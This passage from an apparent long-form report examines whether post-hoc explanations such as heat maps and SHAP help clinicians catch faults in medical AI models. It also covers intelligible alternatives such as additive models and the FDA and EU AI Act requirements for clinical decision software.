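Radiologists with heat maps scored 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. On those, radiologists wrongly reported a lesion about 32% of the time without heat maps and 23% with them (calculated from the figures above). Fewer false positives could spare many patients an unnecessary CT scan.

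The radiologists did not, however, get better at catching the model's mistakes. With heat maps they followed 82.1% of its correct outputs, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The drop in overruling is uncertain, because the model's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 50 images. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true only in their other experiment, in which 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards and overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without.

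Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If c is the share of correct outputs, the radiologists' figures give

change in accuracy = c × 9.7 − (1 − c) × 6.9 percentage points

The model was right on 90% of the images, so the heat maps raised the radiologists' overall accuracy by about eight points. If the radiologists behaved the same way with a worse model, the maps would lower their accuracy once fewer than 42% of the model's outputs were correct. Few hospitals would buy a model that inaccurate, but a model that is good overall can be that inaccurate for a particular group. If it were wrong about every asthmatic, and asthmatics made up 5% of patients, heat maps would lower the radiologists' accuracy for asthmatics by 6.9 points. That would take only about a third of a point off the overall average.

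Some favourable studies could not have detected this kind of harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, so agreeing with it was always the right choice.

### Doctors who gave their own answer first

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing a heat map. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen SmoothGrad to produce the heat maps because it best reflected the model's computation. The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's answer and 88.5% with the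 heat map as well. The further gain with the heat map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

The counts of changed answers are more informative. After seeing the model's answer, the doctors changed 44 of 759 answers, always to agree with the model, and 36 of these changes were correct. After seeing the heat map they changed only 13, nine correctly and four incorrectly. The model was wrong in 89 of the 759 cases. In those cases, the number of correct answers changed as follows:

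| | Correct answers when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 50 of 89 (56%) |
| With the model's answer | 42 of 89 (47%) |
| With the heat map as well | 43 of 89 (48%) |

The model's wrong answers led doctors to abandon eight correct ones, and the heat maps offset only one of these losses. This is a small example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they provided no reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. The order of the steps may also have contributed, since a doctor who has just considered the same scan twice has little reason to change the answer again.

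Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, got a similar result with 31 medical geneticists identifying genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They too answered before seeing the model's output. When the model was wrong, its output lowered their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, whether or not they also saw heat maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The group with these explanations lost more confidence, which suggests the explanations raised some doubt, but not enough to help them choose correctly.

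### Shuffled and corrected explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a model that recommends insulin doses, each with a list of the factors behind it. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without help, with the recommended dose, and with both the dose and the explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with both, though the last improvement was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10.

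In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that effects were attached to the wrong factors. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four clinicians with the least experience. The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so part of the decline may reflect lower confidence, which is a reasonable response to an explanation that makes no sense. The experiment shows that clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. However, because it paired bad explanations with sound recommendations, it did not test whether a good explanation helps clinicians notice a bad recommendation.

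More seriously for anyone looking for faults, the researchers had three specialists review the study's regular explanations and added constraints until the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's dose before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which is medically wrong, while the constrained explanation showed it raising the dose.

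But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the model that calculates the dose. If the original explanation was faithful, it had revealed a fault in the model, and correcting the explanation hid that fault. A panel that corrected explanations of the pneumonia network in this way would probably have first removed the asthma effect from them. Experts in the insulin study judged 74.3% of the constrained items entirely correct, compared with 52.5% of the original ones, but they checked the items against medical knowledge, not against the model.

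### What the reviews found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. About two thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. But only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

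Both studies that found a safety benefit used explanations designed to make doctors think harder. One showed similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The studies had only 16 and 10 participants. The review describes explanations based on examples as more promising than heat maps, but its strongest study of them tested 118 people who were not medical experts, and mainly measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

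Larger or more realistic studies of heat maps were less encouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians used a COVID-19 model with Grad-CAM maps during their ordinary work and did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The review also discusses an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, although the researchers had drawn those maps by hand. An eye-tracking study found that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

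The review omits both the trial by Jabbour and colleagues and the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. This is a large omission, because the trial alone had 457 participants and the review's 51 studies had 861 in total. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of research, including 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported a benefit and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the model too much. Some studies fall into both groups, and counting studies gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial.

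### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps probably depends most on the kind of error. The model in the radiologists' study made occasional mistakes, and its heat maps marked places a radiologist could check for a lesion. The age model in the trial was wrong for a consistent reason. To recognise that reason, a clinician had to understand that the colour on the bones showed what the prediction was based on, realise that bones have little to do with pneumonia, and discount the score. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

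This flaw was also easier to see than many real ones would be. If a model had relied on the overall brightness of the lungs, its heat map would have looked sensible. A warning might have helped, as it did in the experiment with dog-breed classifiers, but a hospital can only warn doctors about faults that somebody already suspects.

Experience may explain some of the differences. The radiologists had worked in their field for an average of 13.5 years and were doing a familiar task. Participants in the trial had a median age of 34 and were interpreting X-rays as part of a general diagnosis. In the insulin study, the shuffled explanations were most harmful among junior clinicians. But the studies also differed in task, model and explanation, so it is unclear how much experience contributed.

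There is even less evidence about time pressure, because none of these experiments compared rushed clinicians with unhurried ones. The radiologists were more accurate with heat maps and no slower, spending a little over ten seconds on each image either way. Ten seconds is enough to check a coloured spot for a lesion, but perhaps not to work out why a model is using the wrong part of an image.

Asking doctors to answer before they see the model's answer is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, because it gives them an independent opinion to compare with the model's. The neurosurgeons and geneticists answered first and still gave up correct answers. They might have given up more otherwise, but neither study included a group that saw the model's answer from the start, so the effect of answering first remains unknown.

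### The case for imperfect explanations

In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue that critics have demanded too much of these explanations. The critics include Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who in 2021 called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". As Hatherley and colleagues present it, the critics' main complaint is that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's computation and therefore cannot deliver the understanding and safety that their supporters promise. A related complaint is that even an accurate account of how a model reached its answer does not justify a doctor in accepting it.

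Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the computation. They give three main reasons:

- It can make doctors who use the model more accurate. Their main evidence is the gain of 4.7 points among radiologists.
- It can help users predict how the model's output would change if the input changed, which is a practical kind of understanding.
- It can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about how a company built and tested the model.

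They add that human experts also give explanations that are biased or do not match how they reached a judgement, and that medicine relies on them anyway.

The evidence supports the first reason, but not everything they draw from it. They repeat the original paper's general statement and attribute the radiologists' gain partly to better overruling of wrong predictions, but the radiologists overruled fewer of those predictions. The second reason would matter a great deal for safety, because a doctor who could predict how adding asthma to a record would change the model's output would notice the asthma rule. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved such predictions. But SHAP and similar scores can be identical for models that respond in opposite ways to the same change, so they can't guarantee that improvement for every model.

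The comparison with human experts is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all imperfect explanations, but it is less reassuring about systematic faults. A doctor's mistaken belief about asthma affects that doctor's own patients, and colleagues can question it, whereas a model with the same fault repeats it in every hospital that uses it. Even a good explanation of the fault helps only if the people reading it recognise the problem.

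Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious correlations, which is the point that matters most for an audit. They consider explanations only a partial solution and also recommend training clinicians and monitoring models after deployment. To reduce automation bias, they propose measures such as making doctors wait 30 seconds or commit to an answer before seeing the model's advice. Their disagreement with Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. They successfully rebut the claim that these explanations are worthless to doctors, but the critics' doubts about safety largely remain.

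### One patient's diagnosis and the model as a whole

A radiologist who checks a spot highlighted by an explanation and finds no lesion learns something useful about that patient, but very little about how the model handles other patients. A doctor can also diagnose every patient correctly by ignoring a faulty model, without knowing what is wrong with it.

Doctors will also struggle to discover a fault that affects few patients. Suppose a model underestimates the risk of death for pregnant women with pneumonia, who make up one in 200 of its patients, and each doctor sees ten predictions a week. A doctor will see one of these patients about every 20 weeks. Even a doctor who overrules the prediction will probably see it as an isolated mistake.

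Fifty such doctors would see about ten pregnant patients in four weeks. If they overruled the model's predictions for half of these patients and recorded why, someone who read all the records might notice that five overrides concerned pregnancy. That would be good evidence of a fault and a reason to test the model directly. A lack of overrides would be much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because clinicians can miss signs of a fault. In the Michigan trial, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the heat map highlighted the bones.

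## Repairing the model or replacing it with one that can be read

Suppose an auditor finds a harmful pattern through doctors' overrides, and a direct test confirms it. The hospital can ask the developer to repair the black box, or it can switch to an intelligible model, whose terms people can read, check and edit directly.

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair the 1990s pneumonia network: retrain it without the asthma variable, retrain it without the asthmatic patients, or relabel all the asthmatics in the training data as deaths. A fourth option is to retrain it under a constraint that stops asthma from lowering the prediction, but each of these repairs causes a new problem.

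### What each repair breaks

Take the earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, in which 5% of the 100 asthmatics die, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose that 90 of the asthmatics have an inhaler prescription, and so do ten of the other patients. If the developer deletes the asthma column and retrains, the model can use the inhaler column instead, as in the SHAP example:

risk with an inhaler = (90 × 5% + 10 × 11%) / 100 = 5.6%

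risk without an inhaler = (10 × 5% + 890 × 11%) / 900 = 10.9%

The 90 asthmatics with inhalers still get a predicted risk almost as low as before. Ten patients without asthma now get the same low prediction, although their predictions were correct before the repair. The fault is also harder to find because no column is called "asthma" any more.

Removing the asthmatic patients from the training data avoids the inhaler problem, since the remaining patients with inhalers die at the ordinary rate. But the model then gives asthmatics the same risk as an ordinary patient with the same findings, about 11%, although 30% of them might die without intensive care. If the asthma column stays in, every entry in it is "no", so training does little to determine how the network responds to a "yes", which could raise or lower the predicted risk.

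Relabelling the asthmatics as deaths keeps them in hospital, but the model learns that asthmatics almost always die and can no longer separate mild cases from severe ones. In the example, the death rate in the training data rises from 10.4% to 19.9%. Caruana and colleagues object that relabelling confuses care with death.

Constraining the model so that asthma cannot lower predicted risk usually has the same effect as deleting the asthma column, though it looks more principled. Asthma is associated with lower risk in the records, so the best fit the constraint allows is usually an asthma effect of zero. The model then uses inhalers as a proxy for asthma again, unless the developer constrains that variable too. None of the four repairs supplies the missing data on how many asthmatics would die at home.

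In an image, a shortcut has no column to delete. Müller and Berens compared repairs for image networks such as their fluid detector, which could use the patient's sex as a shortcut. The simplest is rebalancing, which repeats images of the rarer combinations, such as men with fluid if most positive images come from women. Another is adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict sex from the network's internal activity:

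training error = error in detecting fluid − λ × error in predicting sex

Because of the minus sign, training favours activity from which sex cannot be predicted, and λ sets how strongly. Other methods split the activity into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalise any statistical dependence between them. Combining rebalancing with this separation gave the best results. However, all of these repairs require somebody to name the shortcut and record it for the training images. They may also discard real differences between men and women that help with the diagnosis.

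### Curves instead of weights

In logistic regression, each variable has a single weight, which can only make risk rise or fall in a straight line. A generalised additive model gives each variable a curve instead, and can add terms for pairs of variables:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid showing the extra effect of variables i and j together. A reader can work out a patient's prediction by looking up each value and adding them. The curves are part of the model, so they show its behaviour without approximation, unlike a partial dependence plot.

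Caruana and colleagues used a version built from small decision trees, now known as the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Training has four steps:

1. Fit a small tree to one variable, add its output to that variable's curve, and move on to the next variable, using the errors that remain. Go round all the variables many times.
2. Freeze the curves and calculate the remaining errors.
3. Rank all pairs of variables by how well they account for those errors, and fit terms for the best few in the same way.
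4. Repeat the process on random resamples of the patients, average the results, and use their spread to draw error bars.

For pneumonia, the researchers trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients and tested on the rest. The model had 46 curves and ten pairwise terms, or 56 terms in all. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, training on 195,901 patients. The AUCs were:

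| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia test set contained about 470 deaths, so each AUC in that column is uncertain by roughly 0.02 either way, although comparisons on the same patients are more precise. Logistic regression was at a disadvantage because it used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 69 to 72. The additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 with the same ranges. The table omits the neural network, which according to the paper had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records. That would put the network about level with the additive model.

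### Deleting or redrawing a term

In the additive model, the asthma pattern appeared as a small graph, lower for "yes" than for "no". An editor can set this term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift predictions up or down overall.

Caruana advises developers to leave suspect variables in during training and edit them afterwards. If the asthma and inhaler columns are both present, the model can attribute the whole difference in risk to asthma and none to inhalers, and deleting the asthma term then removes the pattern for everybody. After the deletion, the model still gives asthmatics the 11% risk of an ordinary patient. Raising that to 30% means adding about 1.2 to the log-odds, and a doctor has to judge that number because it cannot be confirmed from the records.

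Caruana and colleagues would edit the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain in the same way if further investigation confirmed that treatment explained them. Caruana's slides also list an obstructed airway among the conditions that appeared to lower the risk.

Software can make some edits automatically. The predicted risk fell slightly for patients over 100, probably because there were so few of them, and Caruana shows a repair that stops the curve from falling with age. One method averages neighbouring stretches of a curve that are in the wrong order. On the creatinine curve from the Boston intensive-care records, this would turn the peak and the fall beyond it into a plateau. The plateau would be lower than the original peak, so the model would still underestimate the risk for some very ill patients.

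### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use intelligible models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would itself be an intelligible model that could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users cannot know which.

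Rudin's argument is strong against surrogate models presented as stand-ins for the whole black box. It also applies to the broad claim that a model contains *no* harmful pattern. It is weaker against narrow claims such as "Changing asthma from no to yes lowers the prediction for 14,000 of these 14,199 patients," which can be exactly true without reproducing the model.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily trade off, and says she had not encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In her work on New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. She also describes a list of three rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. She suspects that such cases are common because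 limited data often permit many models of similar accuracy, and a large set of models probably includes a readable one.

### Accuracy on clinical tables

Recent benchmarks contradict the strongest form of this view. TabArena ranks prediction methods on 51 data sets from many fields using Elo scores, the system that chess players use. A lead of d points gives an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

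In the October 2026 ranking, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, the best EBM scored 1,254 and LightGBM, a standard boosted-tree system, scored 1,410, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets. The top method scored 1,957 and should beat the EBM on 98%. The leading methods are mostly tabular foundation models, networks that take a table of past cases as input and predict new ones without further training. They have improved quickly. In results from *TabArena* (2025), the top method was only 37 points ahead of LightGBM.

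Elo scores count a narrow win the same as a large one, and most of these data sets are not medical. Differences on clinical tables are often small. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression with TabPFN, one of the foundation models, on nine clinical classification tasks. Their AUCs were within 0.016 of each other on eight tasks, and logistic regression was ahead on two of those eight. On the ninth, which used kidney data, TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688.

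Individual clinical studies vary just as much. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* found that boosted trees beat logistic regression in an emergency department by 0.015, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.040. In *Clinical risk stratification of stroke caregiver distress*, the AUCs were 0.890 for boosted trees and 0.733 for logistic regression. This larger gap does not show that the task needs a black box, because logistic regression is a weak example of an intelligible model, and adding a few nonlinear terms might have closed much of the gap.

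Additive models tend to fall behind when the outcome depends on several variables acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Pairwise terms help, and so do curves that change with a patient's other characteristics. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model with such curves that matched or beat boosted trees on six of ten classification data sets, but on only three of 14 data sets where the task was to predict a quantity. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) measured AUCs on a large diabetes data set of 0.825 for a linear model, 0.829 for an EBM without pairwise terms and 0.831 for an EBM with them, so the extra flexibility made little difference there.

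A hospital cannot easily tell in advance which kind of task it has. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven intelligible methods on 79 classification data sets. They found no stable ranking, and the data's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a developer has to try several.

Developers sometimes choose a black box even when a simpler model does about as well. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* reports comparable performance for boosted trees and LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak variables. The researchers chose the trees, partly because SHAP could explain individual predictions. But the weights of a LASSO model already show how each variable affects the prediction.

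### Prototypes and concepts for images

An additive model is no help with an X-ray, because a curve for one pixel's brightness means nothing. The two main candidates for intelligible image models are prototype networks and concept bottlenecks.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images that it has selected as typical of each class:

class score = Σₖ wₖ × (similarity of the best-matching part to prototype k)

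A network that identifies birds might use a sparrow's head, throat and feathers as prototypes. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. Their comparisons of the image with the prototypes determine the prediction, whereas a heat map only describes it afterwards.

Prototypes do not, however, show what makes two parts similar. If a prototype for a collapsed lung includes a chest tube, a match could be based on the trapped air, the tube or both. Heat maps have the same ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that the learned parts sometimes do not correspond to anything people recognise, and that prototypes may be unsuitable for some medical tasks.

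A concept bottleneck makes the prediction in two stages:

image → scores for named concepts → diagnosis

The first stage might score fluid, an enlarged heart and a chest tube. The second stage uses only those scores, so an auditor can read how much each contributes, or set "chest tube" to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. This makes a shortcut easy to remove if it has its own score. But the first stage is still a black box, and could score "fluid" from a hospital's marker instead of the fluid itself.

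The scores can also carry information about things other than the concepts they are named for, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network gives fluid a score of 0.8 on ordinary X-rays and 0.9 on those from a portable machine. The second stage can then use the difference as a sign of severe illness, although "portable machine" is not on the list of concepts. Rounding each score to yes or no would prevent this, but would also discard the difference between a trace of fluid and a lot.

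*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that networks with a concept bottleneck are frequently less accurate than the same networks without one, because the concepts do not capture everything useful in the image. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) points out that the usual concepts describe the whole image, so they leave out where a finding lies. Rudin's claim is therefore much less well supported for medical images than for tabular data.

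### What a reader can miss

The readmission model had 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. One patient had been to the hospital 40 times, and another had received several chemotherapy drugs. These explanations were exact, but they could not show how the model treats other patients. At a minute per term, reading the whole model would take 74 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Although that is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a product that thousands of patients will depend on, somebody still has to do the reading.

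Koike argues that the grids for pairwise terms in existing models are often so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. He proposes restricting each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or valley, and a model with 15 such terms scored 0.824 on the diabetes data.

Models with the same accuracy can give different impressions. Suppose that in a hospital's records exactly the same patients have asthma and an inhaler. These three additive models then make identical predictions for every patient on record (the numbers are changes in log-odds):

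| | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Patient with both | Patient with asthma but no inhaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Model 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

A doctor would object to the asthma term in model 1 and approve of the one in model 3, although both models would send the same asthmatics home. Training that adjusts the variables in turn, in small steps, tends to produce something like model 2, which splits the effect between related terms. Deleting only the asthma term from model 2 removes half of the pattern, so related terms have to be read and edited together. Caruana and colleagues also caution that adding or removing a variable and retraining can change the shape of the other terms.

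Finally, a reader can see a pattern and fail to recognise it as harmful. In the readmission model, babies under about two months old had a lower risk of returning. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this is partly because hospitals do not release newborns who are in danger. If staff used the score to send newborns home sooner, they would repeat the asthma mistake, even though the pattern sounds sensible. People are also good at inventing reasons for a curve. The researchers suggest that pneumonia risk might jump at 67 because of retirement, but acknowledge that they could not rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables.

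### When a black box is defensible

A developer who wants to use a black box should first show what it adds over a simpler model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to additive models and then to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate intelligible methods are on the same task. The case for a black box would be weak in the emergency department, where the difference of 0.015 could be due to chance. On the kidney data, the gain of 0.13 means that the model correctly ranks 130 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients, and giving that up could also harm people. But a more flexible model may score higher partly because it has learned more patterns like the asthma rule.

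A black-box model is easier to defend when its output does not decide anybody's treatment, as with a forecast of how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need. The same is true when a person can check each output directly, as a radiologist can when a model marks a spot as a possible lesion.

If a black box guides treatment, an intelligible model can still help audit it. An auditor can train an additive model on the same records, look for suspect patterns in it, and test the black box directly for each one. This search will miss patterns that the additive model cannot represent, such as an effect that appears only when three conditions coincide. Those patterns may be what makes the black box more accurate, so evidence about them has to come from patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that compares care with and without the black box.

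## What regulators require and what to record before clinical use

American and European rules mostly require information about what a medical model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Developers still often add explanations because they expect regulators to demand them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), however, describes explainability as something regulators increasingly write into their rules.

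### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains how it applies them. To be exempt, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors
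2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Explanations matter for the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A developer can do most of this without a post-hoc explanation.

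One of FDA's examples comes closer to requiring an explanation. A program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and discloses its purpose and intended users. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because clinicians cannot tell which key variables influenced a recommendation. FDA does not ask for evidence that a list of SHAP values, which might seem to supply this information, is faithful to the model.

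Software that fails the criterion can still reach the market, but FDA regulates it as a device. An explanation that helps a product pass therefore also helps it avoid that oversight. The guidance is not binding. It also does not cover what FDA requires of devices, so its most specific advice about explanation concerns software that the agency does not regulate as a device.

A pneumonia triage model would probably be a device, however well its developer explained it. According to FDA, clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and urgency makes automation bias worse. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA briefing for industry, staff confirmed that a program predicting a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. A program that only lists guideline-based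 options for adults with pneumonia symptoms can be exempt. A network that analyzes chest X-rays fails the first criterion regardless of how well it is explained.

In 2024, FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator issued transparency principles for machine-learning devices. These principles are voluntary too. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and its logic when available.

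### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and a medical model can become high-risk in two ways. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (text published by the Future of Life Institute). A pneumonia model that sorts patients in an emergency department would probably be covered by that list, while a network that grades X-rays in a clinic would probably be high-risk only as a device. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk.

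Three articles of the Act are relevant to explanation. Article 13 covers the instructions a supplier gives to a hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. A supplier that knew its model treated asthma as protective would presumably have to disclose this. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", and performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

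Article 14 requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A supplier might use a post-hoc explanation to meet the requirement, but the article does not require one.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. It does not cover devices that are high-risk only because of device law. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation covers the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A hospital might meet this requirement by telling a patient that the model estimated a low risk, that her oxygen level was normal, and that the doctor therefore sent her home.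 She might never learn that her asthma had lowered the estimate.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies in practice yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but patients probably cannot use it until the high-risk classification takes effect. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

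The rules for devices may also change before 2028. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and can then limit requirements including Articles 13 and 14. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

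| Text | Does it demand a post-hoc explanation? | Does it demand information on performance and limits? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | No specific method, but clinicians should be able to see the key variables | Yes, as a recommendation for software seeking exemption |
| FDA, Canadian and British principles | No | Yes, but voluntary |
| Article 13 | No, only a description of explanation features where applicable | Yes |
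| Article 14 | No | Yes, enough for effective oversight |
| Article 86 | No, it demands an explanation of the decision and the system's role | No |

None of these texts specifically calls for a manufacturer to show that its explanations are faithful. A hospital that wants to rely on the explanations should ask for evidence of this before buying.

### What the CLIX-M checklist leaves out

CLIX-M, the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, covers explanations in more detail than the regulators' requirements do. Its 14 items include the explanation's purpose, stability and limitations, and whether clinicians can act on it. It is a useful guide for reporting a study, and its developers call it provisional.

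Some checklist items could work against a search for harmful patterns. Clinicians rate each explanation from "very incoherent" to "very coherent" by how well it fits their own reasoning, so a faithful explanation of the asthma rule would get a low rating. Correctness is scored separately, against ground truth where available. For images, however, the suggested measure is whether the explanation highlights the right region, which tests the model and the explanation together, as the chest X-ray benchmark showed.

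Another item is to compare the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. This could expose many faults, but it might miss the asthma rule, which made predictions more accurate on the recorded patients. Brankovic and colleagues also advise showing clinicians only highly relevant variables that they can act on, with others as optional context. Clinicians in the emergency department can't change whether a patient has asthma, so a dashboard designed this way might leave it out.

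CLIX-M has no items for a planted-flaw test, monitoring after release or withdrawing the model. Monitoring and withdrawal are outside its purpose, which is to evaluate explanations, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs all three.

### A release record for a pneumonia model

Suppose three hospitals are considering a black-box model that estimates the risk that an adult with pneumonia will die within 30 days. Their record before clinical use could begin with the intended action: "If the estimate is below 1%, the screen displays a suggestion of home treatment and the doctor decides. Otherwise it displays no suggestion. Staff do not use the estimate to allocate intensive-care beds."

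Next, the team asks emergency doctors, nurses and chest physicians which patients they treat sooner, which tests they skip and why. These conversations produce a list of patterns that might mislead the model. The team then tests each pattern by editing records and running the model again. All the numbers here are invented, and each upper bound has 95% confidence on its own:

| Suspected pattern | Test | Result | Decision |
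|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Add asthma and related entries to 600 records with estimates of 1% to 3% | No suggestion changes to home care (upper bound 0.5%) | No home suggestion for asthmatics, because too few were treated at home |
| Chest pain lowers risk | Add chest pain to 600 similar records | Nine suggestions change to home care | Return the model to the developer for repair |
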